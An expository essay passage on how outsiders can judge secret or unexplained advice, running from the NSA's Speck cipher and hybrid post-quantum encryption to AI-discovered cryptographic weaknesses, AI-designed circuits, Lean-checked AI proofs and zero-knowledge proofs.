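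Google announced Adiantum in February 2019, exactly a year after Biggers had proposed Speck. Crowley and Biggers (2019) said in *Introducing Adiantum* that Google intended to end the exemption and require encryption on all new Android devices. Refusing Speck therefore delayed encryption on cheap phones by at most a year, and probably less, since Speck would also have taken time to reach phones.

### Was the refusal a mistake?

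Speck is probably a sound cipher. In May 2018, when it had been public for five years, the best public attack on Speck128/256 reached 25 of its 34 rounds, according to Biggers, leaving 26% of the rounds as a safety margin. ISO would hardly have confirmed its radio-tag standard for Simon in 2024 if somebody had broken Simon.

Supporters thought this record should decide the matter. The NSA counted more than 70 papers analysing the two ciphers. Paul Crowley, the Google cryptographer who designed Adiantum with Biggers, argued that breaking an NSA cipher would be a prize for anyone in the field, so the failure to break Speck was some evidence of its security. Biggers told Donenfeld that he would probably think differently of the same algorithm if its designers had worked elsewhere. He also asked whether Donenfeld wanted to remove SM4, a Chinese government standard that Linux had just added.

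But differential cryptanalysis had stayed secret for about sixteen years, and Speck had been public for only five. Biggers answered that a secret attack on Speck would probably also work on other ciphers built from addition, rotation and XOR. Adiantum uses one of these ciphers, ChaCha, so it could be vulnerable too. However, the best public attack on ChaCha reached only 7 of the 12 rounds that Adiantum uses, a margin of 42%, and ChaCha's designer was not an intelligence agency with a reason to keep the margin thin.

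The opponents thought the NSA no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt. "I don't trust the designers," the Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman told Menn. Two other participants titled their account of the affair *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (Ashur and Luykx, 2018). Even Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, said trust in US government participants was now "non-existent".

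The critics wanted to know which attacks Speck's designers had tried, how they had estimated the effect of those attacks, and how they had chosen the number of rounds. The designers could answer these questions. Demanding proof that Speck had no weakness would have been unfair, because no designer can prove that about a cipher of this kind. Donenfeld accepted SHA-2, a family of hash functions from the NSA, so he was not rejecting everything the agency made. If Biggers was right that rival ciphers came with even less explanation, the critics did ask more of the NSA than of other designers. The agency's record justified that, since it had compromised a cryptographic standard and the designers of the rival ciphers had not.

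The refusal was reasonable even if Speck is sound, because overseers had other good options. Most devices could run AES. For the rest, LEA with a 128-bit key was only 7% slower than Speck with a key of the same length, although fewer researchers had studied it. Google could also build a replacement from published parts, without the NSA's help. ISO could also have asked for more rounds. Six more rounds would have raised Speck's margin against the best public attack from 26% to 37.5% and slowed it by about 18%. Because these alternatives were nearly as good, even a modest suspicion of the NSA was enough reason to refuse Speck.

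The opponents could not have known in April 2018 how well this would turn out. That month, Crowley (2018) had a written proof for the new method but no working program, and hoped for a little over 7 cycles per byte. HPolyC took almost twice that. If it had been too slow for cheap phones, Google would have had to use LEA or leave the phones unencrypted for longer. That delay would have harmed people who could afford only the cheapest phones, not the delegates who voted against Speck.

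## NSA advice on post-quantum encryption in 2025 and 2026

ISO could refuse Speck without losing much because good alternatives existed. The NSA's more recent advice is about replacing the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, which a large quantum computer could break. Organisations have to replace it before anyone builds such a machine, and almost no cryptographer opposes the change. Cryptographers do disagree about whether to keep the old encryption alongside the new as a precaution. In December 2026 the NSA also told organisations to hurry, partly because of discoveries it would not describe.

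### ML-KEM and hybrid encryption

Ciphers such as AES work only if both parties already share a key. A browser and a website that have never been in contact use public-key methods to agree on one. Until recently, those methods used elliptic curves or RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A large quantum computer could break both. Post-quantum encryption runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly with a quantum computer.

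ML-KEM is the main post-quantum method for agreeing on keys. The browser chooses a secret list of numbers, *s*, and publishes a table of numbers, *A*, together with

*b* = *A* × *s* + *e*

where *e* is a list of small random errors. Without the errors, anyone could find *s* by solving simple equations. With them, cryptographers know of no practical way to do it. The website uses *A* and *b* to encrypt a random value that only the holder of *s* can recover, and both sides turn that value into a key. Researchers from universities and companies, most of them in Europe, designed the method. NIST made it a standard in 2024 after an open competition.

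Hybrid encryption, in this setting, means running an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM side by side and putting both results through a hash function:

key = H(elliptic-curve secret, ML-KEM secret)

An attacker who learns only one of the two secrets cannot calculate the key. The most common hybrid on the web pairs ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method called X25519.

### How a hybrid reduces the need for trust

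An overseer who replaces an elliptic curve with ML-KEM improves security only if, while the data still matters, an attacker is less likely to break ML-KEM than the curve. That comparison takes into account any weakness in ML-KEM that the informed party knows about and has not disclosed.

An overseer who adds ML-KEM and keeps the curve does not have to make that comparison, because the attacker must break both, and the chance of that is at most the smaller of *c* and *m*. If the breaks are independent, the chance is *c* × *m*. The table shows the chance of exposure for two imaginary overseers who both put *c* at 30% but disagree about ML-KEM.

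| Method | Overseer who trusts ML-KEM (*m* = 5%) | Overseer who suspects it (*m* = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve alone | 30% | 30% |
| ML-KEM alone | 5% | 60% |
| Hybrid | 1.5% | 18% |

Even a suspicious overseer does better by adding ML-KEM to the old method in a hybrid than by refusing it. The overseer therefore needs almost no confidence in the advice to add ML-KEM, but the confidence needed to drop the old method depends on how much the overseer trusts that method.

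The precaution has already worked once. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested a hybrid of X25519 and a post-quantum method called SIKE on real web connections. SIKE survived almost five years of scrutiny in NIST's competition before two researchers in Belgium broke it in 2022, in about an hour on an ordinary processor. Anyone who had recorded the experiment's traffic still had to break X25519 to read it.

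Hybrids add little overhead when they run. At the strength that browsers commonly use, ML-KEM sends 2,272 bytes between the two computers, and X25519 adds 64, an increase of less than 3%. Hybrids make more work for the people who maintain the software, who have two methods to program, test and certify, and must eventually remove the elliptic curve in another round of changes. A programming error in either half could also expose the whole machine, a risk not included in the multiplication above.

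The hybrid also adds no protection beyond ML-KEM's if an attacker can already break the elliptic curve. Nor does the method work for every kind of system. In the LWN exchange that included farnz, another reader, johill, gave the example of protocols that turn a shared password into a key. If such a hybrid is carelessly designed, an attacker who can check password guesses against either half can discover the password and defeat both halves.

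### The dispute over ML-KEM alone in TLS

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open body whose participants write the internet's technical standards, including TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. Its TLS working group has been considering a document that specifies how to use ML-KEM alone, without an elliptic curve.

Daniel Bernstein, who designed X25519 and co-wrote the history of Dual_EC_DRBG, has campaigned against the document since 2025. He argues that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, are pressing standards bodies to endorse encryption weaker than the hybrids already in use, and that manufacturers go along because the NSA is a large customer.

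The NSA's purchasing rules favour using ML-KEM alone. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, explains in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that CNSA 2.0, the agency's list of algorithms for national security systems, allows only ML-KEM and, for digital signatures, ML-DSA for general use. He adds that the agency had recommended against hybrids until December 2026. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

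Supporters of the document reply that it would not require anyone to do anything. The IETF would mark the option as not recommended, and browsers and large websites have already adopted hybrids. The official registry of TLS options already contains numbers for ML-KEM alone, so manufacturers can build it whether or not the IETF publishes the document.

This is a fair answer for most web users, but Dual_EC_DRBG was optional too, yet it became the default in RSA's software. An option can spread through purchasing rules and default settings without anyone recommending it. The registry argument can also be used against publication, because if manufacturers can already use ML-KEM alone, the IETF would do them little harm by declining to publish.

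ML-KEM itself gives much less cause for suspicion than Dual_EC_DRBG did. The NSA did not design it, and it has no fixed table chosen by its designers. Instead, a hash function generates a new table *A* for each key from a random seed, which is a form of verifiable generation, so nobody can have planted a secret number like the one behind Dual_EC_DRBG. If the NSA can break ML-KEM, it must know a general attack on the mathematics. Other governments could discover such an attack too, and use it against the American secrets that the NSA requires ML-KEM to protect.

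At the IETF, the chairs of a working group decide such questions by judging whether there is "rough consensus", which depends partly on whether the group has dealt with the objections. The TLS group's chairs held successive calls for consensus on the document in 2026. Participants sometimes publish counts of supporters and opponents, but a majority does not settle the matter, and readers cannot tell from a count how many supporters work for companies that sell to the NSA. The IETF has meanwhile published a specification for hybrids, RFC 10024.

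### Which precedent applies?

In December 2025, LWN readers compared the dispute to DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. One of them, farnz, wrote that the NSA might have either a bad or a good reason to prefer ML-KEM alone. It might be able to break ML-KEM, in which case the IETF should insist on hybrids. Or it might know how to break every existing hybrid but be unable to say so because its codebreakers were using the attack, in which case the IETF should take the advice. Dual_EC_DRBG was a precedent for the bad reason and DES for the good one, and farnz thought outsiders might not learn for decades which applied this time.

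johill agreed that the agency's motives were unknowable but thought a general attack on hybrids highly unlikely. Designers combine methods in several different ways, so one attack would hardly defeat them all. The hybrid in TLS joins the two secrets and puts them through a strong hash function. Even if one half failed so badly that it always produced zeros, an attacker who did not know the other secret could not predict the result.

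farnz answered that the agency might have a hundred separate tools that between them broke all the hybrids. It might even have broken both hybrids and ML-KEM alone, with one part of the agency recommending ML-KEM for security and another recommending it for the opposite reason.

johill had the better of this argument. A hundred tools are possible, but each would have to defeat a combination without defeating both of its parts. In TLS that leaves the hash function as the main target, and TLS depends on the same kind of hash function when it uses ML-KEM alone. An attack there would give the IETF no reason to drop the elliptic curve. The remaining danger is programming errors, which an honest agency could warn about without revealing a secret attack.

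Outsiders could not judge the S-boxes of DES without knowing a secret attack, but anyone can follow the reasoning needed to compare a hybrid with ML-KEM alone. The IETF can therefore conclude that keeping the elliptic curve is safer without resolving the NSA's motives. It would then have to decide only whether greater simplicity is worth giving up that safety for some users.

### Deadlines before the December notice

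President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 in June 2026. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order that year had already brought the deadline for federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030.

In October NIST published its plan for retiring the old methods, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, discouraging their use without yet forbidding it, and will disallow them after 2035. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives earlier dates for federal systems, 2030 for agreeing on keys and 2031 for digital signatures.

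The plan also confirms that products using hybrid key exchange can qualify for federal certification. Users of Dual_EC_DRBG who chose their own constants lost that certification. An overseer who wants people to use a precaution has to make sure using it does not disqualify them.

### What the agencies and companies disclosed

On 2 December the NSA advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. In the notice, which Valsorda quotes at length, the agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. It also gave a new reason, which was that AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use".

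The same day, the NSA, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement. The three agencies said that, after consulting the companies, they did not think recent advances posed an "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. They still urged industry to upgrade quickly because AI was improving fast. They did not name the companies or the algorithms, or say what kind of discoveries had been made.

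Eight companies endorsed the government's guidance at once in the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026): Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, also supported a faster migration but asked most users to take "a measured approach".

NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed the research Anthropic had reported and was still confident in its post-quantum standards. It asked organisations to speed up their migration, starting with their most critical systems, and said it needed to reconsider how long the older methods would remain adequate. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST also promised a new, more aggressive timetable. NIST had published the previous one five weeks earlier.

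Anthropic and OpenAI gave a fuller account in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed and no software update could remove them. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not "an immediate threat to the public". They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when.

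The statement does not explain why the details are secret, but the obvious reason is that a published attack would help criminals and foreign governments during the years organisations will need to replace the affected methods. IBM and the NSA had a similar reason for hiding differential cryptanalysis. In this case, though, the public at least knows that something is being withheld and what sort of thing it is.

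By 6 December, neither the government nor the companies had identified the affected standards. They also had not said whether the discoveries broke those standards or only weakened some of the assumptions behind them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

### The confusion with Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November, two days before the notice, Anthropic had published AI-generated research describing a faster method of solving certain problems in lattices, the branch of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic said the method did not break either standard in practice, but that the company was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run.

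Outside cryptographers were not alarmed. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steve Bellovin calls the result academically very interesting but says that using it would take a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. Valsorda found it mildly reassuring because it showed that AI companies were trying to break the new standards and that the best they had published was a purely theoretical result.

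Because the NSA did not describe the new discoveries, some people assumed that it meant these papers. Otto linked the two in a news report on the day of the notice. The 5 December statement said they were unrelated, but for three days readers had reason to suspect a weakness in ML-KEM and delay moving to it, whereas the NSA wanted everyone to move sooner. When an informed party withholds its reason, people tend to assume the most readily available one, and they may then do the opposite of what the party advised.

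The lattice papers are relevant to the IETF dispute. ML-KEM is newer than elliptic-curve cryptography, and researchers are still learning how strong its mathematics is. That is a reason to keep a second method alongside it, regardless of what anyone thinks of the NSA.

### How outsiders interpreted the warning

Cryptographers studied the NSA's guidance for clues. The agency told operators to look out for algorithms missing from its approved lists. Valsorda noticed that its examples covered the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, while it accepted the larger curve P-384 and RSA as temporary substitutes. He inferred that the 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Bellovin also took the guidance to mean that some curves were no longer strong enough.

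Matthew Garrett, a security developer who stresses that he is not a cryptographer, was more cautious in *What do we do with keys?* (2026). He explains that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm's absence from the list does not mean that the NSA found it weak. The older of the two lists, CNSA 1.0, already required P-384 or stronger, so a reminder to follow it would single out smaller curves even if nobody had discovered anything. Garrett still found the wording slightly odd.

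Valsorda's interpretation may be right, but it is an inference from a list of examples, and neither the agencies nor the companies have confirmed it. Soghoian collected several other claims, including one that Schneier had heard from an unnamed source, and warned that such information might not be accurate.

The phrase "immediate and widespread threat" was also ambiguous. Valsorda observed that it could describe an attack that was already possible but so expensive that few organisations could carry it out. The agencies had denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI denied that it was immediate, without mentioning how widespread it might become. The companies' wording is more reassuring, although the qualifier "to the public" does not rule out a threat to someone else, such as a government with valuable secrets.

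Some of the confusion came from people who had information they could not share. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said that his company had been briefed and that the matter was serious. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, reports that Prince told people not to ignore the warning, then retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidance. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warning and called the migration a strategic priority, not an emergency. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, said such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

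Few academic cryptographers commented on the unpublished findings. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details have promised secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke, so one can't tell from their silence whether they agree with the official assessment. He adds that the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, turned out to be the most useful source of technical information, while NIST said very little.

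### How much the warning is worth

As with the S-boxes, the secrecy itself tells the overseer almost nothing, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

The eight endorsements are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic and OpenAI made the discoveries, so their endorsements only repeat the original claim. The other companies did not say whether they had examined the findings or were relying on a briefing. Dual_EC_DRBG also had approval from several bodies that had mostly copied one another. But these companies will have to do much of the migration work, so they would have little reason to support an expensive rush they thought unnecessary.

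The changes the two AI companies are making to their own systems are better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have brought their migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems moving sooner. They would be wasting that money if they did not believe the findings. But both companies benefit from publicity about what their unreleased models can do. They also used the statement to argue against slowing such research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

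The NSA had opposed hybrid key exchange, but its new guidance allows it under RFC 10024. According to Valsorda, the agency allowed hybrids because they are the most widely available form of post-quantum encryption, which suggests that it had opposed them only for the sake of simplicity. If the NSA could break ML-KEM but not X25519, it would lose access to every connection that used a hybrid of the two. The change therefore counts in the agency's favour, though less so if it can break both.

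If Valsorda is also right about the 256-bit curves, the usual hybrid has lost some of its value, because it uses one of them, X25519. Users would then depend mainly on ML-KEM, which supporters of using ML-KEM alone have always expected to happen eventually. The hybrid would still be no weaker than ML-KEM, and an attacker would still have to break the curve too. Nobody outside the small group that has seen the findings can say how much work that would take.

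A zero-knowledge proof could in principle have shown that an attack existed without revealing how it worked. The agencies and companies did not offer one in their statements, so outsiders can judge only by what they said and did.

### Whether to follow the advice

An organisation can reasonably follow the NSA's advice without settling any of this. It will have to migrate at some point because of quantum computers, so accepting the warning mostly means doing planned work earlier. If the warning is exaggerated, the organisation loses some money and convenience by acting on it, but if the warning is correct, waiting may expose data permanently, since nobody can re-encrypt traffic that an adversary has already recorded. The threshold for accepting the advice is therefore low, and a hybrid of the old and new methods lowers it further by removing the risk that the new method is worse than the old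 one.

The threshold varies by user. Bellovin points out in SMBlog that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, and that ordinary users probably have different worries. He does not mind if someone can read his Amazon purchases in 75 years. A hospital or a diplomatic service has more to lose from delay than a shop whose records will be worthless in a year or two.

A rushed change to encryption can also take important systems out of service. Soghoian fears a hurried version of the preparations for the year 2000, when organisations had years to plan and test their changes. Valsorda partly addresses this concern by advising organisations to start by adding ML-KEM to key exchange, where the software is already widely available and recorded traffic is at risk. Digital signatures are harder to change, and an attacker cannot forge one retroactively, so the NSA accepts P-384 and RSA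 with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap.

In response to the warning, Soghoian raises the old question of whether the NSA had already found these weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. If so, it could have spared the country a rushed migration by disclosing them earlier. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, but he thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

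The NSA's earlier advice does not settle the question. Bellovin recalls that the agency urged users to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005, and in 2015 told those who had not yet moved to save their money for quantum-resistant methods. An organisation that ignored the first recommendation and followed the second would still be using RSA, which the 2026 guidance accepts for now. That looks suggestive in hindsight, but the NSA gave quantum computers as its reason in 2015, and they also threaten RSA.

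NIST's next timetable will show whether it keeps its promise to summarise restricted information that affects a standard. NIST has to decide how soon people must stop using the older methods, and the most important evidence may be findings it cannot publish. Its statement of 3 December named no algorithm and, as Soghoian reads it, did not address the secret discoveries.

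## Changes designed by AI and accepted on a check instead of an explanation

Organisations that received the NSA's warning in December 2026 could not test it, so they had to decide how far to believe it. But an overseer who can test a design change for everything that matters can accept it without knowing why it works or what its designer intended. Engineers and mathematicians now accept AI systems' work this way, and that work often comes without an explanation a person could follow.

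### A circuit for Google's AI chips

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) introduced a system of the same name that improves computer programs by trial and error. Engineers supply a starting program and an evaluator, software that scores candidate programs. Google's Gemini language models propose changes, the evaluator tests the results, and the best candidates become the starting point for further changes.

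One of its proposals was for the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own chip for running AI models. AlphaEvolve rewrote an arithmetic circuit that multiplies matrices, the tables of numbers on which AI models do most of their calculations. Engineers had already heavily optimised the circuit, but the rewrite removed some unnecessary bits. Google DeepMind did not publish the details. As a simple illustration, a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 100 never produces more than 200, which fits in eight bits, so a ninth output wire would always carry a zero and engineers could remove it.

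Before Google put the new circuit into an upcoming chip, the design had to pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that it still worked correctly. Google DeepMind did not specify the methods. If a circuit takes two 8-bit numbers, engineers can test every possible input, since there are only 65,536 pairs. Testing every pair of 32-bit numbers would take almost 600 years at a billion tests a second, so chip designers also use software to prove mathematically that two circuits always give the same output.

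Google DeepMind did not name the people who approved the change either. Google owned both the chip and the system that proposed the change, so it did not have to convince anyone outside the company. Its hardware engineers could also read the proposal, because AlphaEvolve wrote it in Verilog, the language they use.

This was an easy case because the old circuit already did what Google wanted. The engineers could use it as a complete specification for the new one, so they did not need to ask why the bits were unnecessary. The overseer of DES, by contrast, had no old S-boxes to compare with the new ones, and nobody could write a test for resistance to unknown attacks.

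A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, said it had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it directly into the silicon. The company did not explain how engineers had verified the circuit. Its strangeness hardly matters if they proved it equivalent to one they trusted, but it matters more if they relied on a sample of tests, because engineers who do not understand a design are less likely to notice a problem that the tests missed.

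Another of AlphaEvolve's changes was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule frees up an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. In this case, Google DeepMind did count it as an advantage that people could read the code, debug it and predict its behaviour. The engineers wanted better scheduling than before, so they could not test the new rule by checking that it made the same decisions as the old one. They also could not try it on every future workload.

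People still decide what counts as success. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve to speed up software that works on encrypted data without decrypting it. The AI could propose any program, but a human programmer wrote the instructions and set up the evaluator, and only correct, high-scoring programs went back into the database.

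### What a proof checker certifies

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on a method from 1969. Anyone can confirm this by doing the algebra. Most theorems need a long argument instead of a single calculation, but a computer can check the argument too if somebody writes out every step.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author, human or AI, writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts the kernel does not have to trust the author or understand the proof.

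In October 2026 Lean checked a result about 3-SAT that surprised computer scientists. 3-SAT is a logic puzzle with *n* variables, each either true or false. Each condition specifies a value for each of three variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. The solver has to determine whether any assignment satisfies all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes 2^*n* attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every method must take at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Researchers then used it to argue that many other problems were hard.

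On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Apart from less important factors, its running time is at most

2^(*C* × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))

where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n*, which the hypothesis had ruled out. OpenAI published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that is still enough for the refutation. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed, with its own Lean proof. The website that hosts it labels the text as mainly AI-generated and lists the human understanding of it as "some parts".

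Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". He could be this confident without checking it partly because OpenAI's reputation and motives do not affect whether a proof passes the kernel.

### What people still have to read

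The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the statement. It cannot tell whether the statement is the one that people had in mind.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A short Lean version looks right but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, even though it is false because 0 + 0 = 0.

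People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it and readers may think the author has proved something stronger.

People therefore have to compare the Lean statement with the theorem in the paper. Szeider did this for the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean version correctly expressed the intended result with the weaker bound. The refutation was one of 722 papers that OpenAI released that month. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the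 code proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

Just reading the statement can take a lot of work. In October, Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists every finite simple group. They form several infinite families, plus 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

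The kernel checks the proof, so no one has to read its 43.1 million lines. But Xena counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that determine what the theorem means, including definitions of the sporadic groups. They are in an AI-generated library, and in November the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. The author considered the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. But this reasoning would not catch a definition that accidentally let extra groups onto the list, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

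Someone also has to run the checker. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code. The author declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An overseer who suspected the informed party would want to use a machine that party didn't supply. The checker's kernel can also have faults. Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that could let it accept a false proof.

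Even so, a checked proof can be more reliable than an explanation. Mathematicians had accepted the human proof of the classification for decades, but Axiom's project found 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed repair, besides many small errors. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes the most serious one, a problem in a published argument for a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they had to prove another way. OpenAI has also retracted three of the papers it released without Lean code, after they turned out to contain a sign error.

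### Simpler proofs for human readers

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof that the hypothesis was false. They accepted slower algorithms than OpenAI's to get arguments that people could follow. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's proof. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and another complexity theorist, Ryan Williams, to verify and study its proof.

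Cryptographers took four years to work out why the NSA had added a rotation to its hash function. The complexity theorists were much faster because OpenAI had published the whole argument, although it was difficult to read.

They wanted an explanation even though the theorem had already been checked, because a check gives little idea of what else follows from the theorem. Fortnow explains that the new algorithm does not speed up the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. He adds that the problems researchers had believed hard because of the hypothesis may still be hard.

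Szeider also found that on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, OpenAI's fastest version tries every possibility. That number has almost 40,000 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to help. The theorem is true and important, but a company deciding whether to replace its software because of it would also need to know about this limit.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

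Readers of a Lean proof can see all of it, but a zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm a claim while the informed party keeps its reasons secret.

Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them. A friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person can check this without learning which is which:

1. The checker holds one ball in each hand and shows them to the friend.
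2. The checker puts both hands behind their back and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls.
3. The checker shows the balls again, and the friend says whether they have changed places.

If the colours differ, the friend will always answer correctly. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance that a bluffer survives 20 rounds is

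(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. By Bayes' rule, a checker who started at even odds would now put the odds at about a million to one that the colours differ.

The checker learns nothing else, because they already knew whether they had swapped the balls. This also means a video of the test would not convince anyone else, since the two friends could have agreed on the answers beforehand. An informed party that wants to convince the public needs a source of challenges that everyone can trust.

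The procedure also shows only that the claim is true, not that the friend means well. Nor can a party use it to prove that it does not know a secret. The NSA could have used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had the secret number behind Dual_EC_DRBG, but not that it had thrown the number away. Verifiable generation would have been the right tool in that case.

### Google's secret quantum circuits

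In March 2026 Google published a zero-knowledge proof about an attack it did not want to reveal. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a quantum computer could break the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the machine's basic units. That is nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates, though no such machine exists yet.

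The researchers had found a more efficient circuit for adding two points on the curve, the step that accounts for most of the resources the attack needs. They worried that publishing it would help attackers, since replacing the affected cryptography will take years. But people who overestimated the resources needed for an attack might put off replacing it. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) points out that an alarming figure without evidence could also damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. Google could have asked a few outsiders to inspect the circuit in confidence, as the Skipjack panel did, but readers would then have had to trust those outsiders.

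Instead, Google wrote a public program that tests a secret circuit on 9,024 inputs. The program generates the inputs from the circuit itself with a hash function, so Google could not choose easy ones. If the circuit were wrong on more than 1% of all inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most

0.99^9024 ≈ 1/2^130.

Google had to make the chance of a successful bluff much smaller than the one in a million of the colour-blind test, because a bluffer tested by a hash function can try circuits in private until one passes. At one in a million, that would take only about a million attempts. The zero-knowledge proof then shows that Google ran the program on some circuit that passed, without revealing the circuit.

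This proof supports only part of Google's estimate. The table gives figures for the version of the circuit that uses fewer qubits. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit made of hundreds of physical qubits, and Toffoli gates are the operations that take most of the running time.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Google has a circuit that adds points correctly on at least 99% of inputs, with at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates | Zero-knowledge proof |
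| The whole attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates | Published calculation, based on 28 such additions |
| A machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could do it in minutes | Assumptions about future hardware |

Even the part with a proof had bugs that made it possible to get an invalid circuit accepted. Gidney (2026) reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that Keegan Ryan found them in Google's public code. Google has fixed them. Ryan could find the bugs because Google had published the test, though not the circuit.

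The secret lasted two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, worked out similar circuits from the Google team's earlier papers and published them in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). His circuits need a few more qubits than Google's and slightly fewer gates. They were better evidence than the zero-knowledge proof, because anyone could examine a circuit of about the size Google had claimed.

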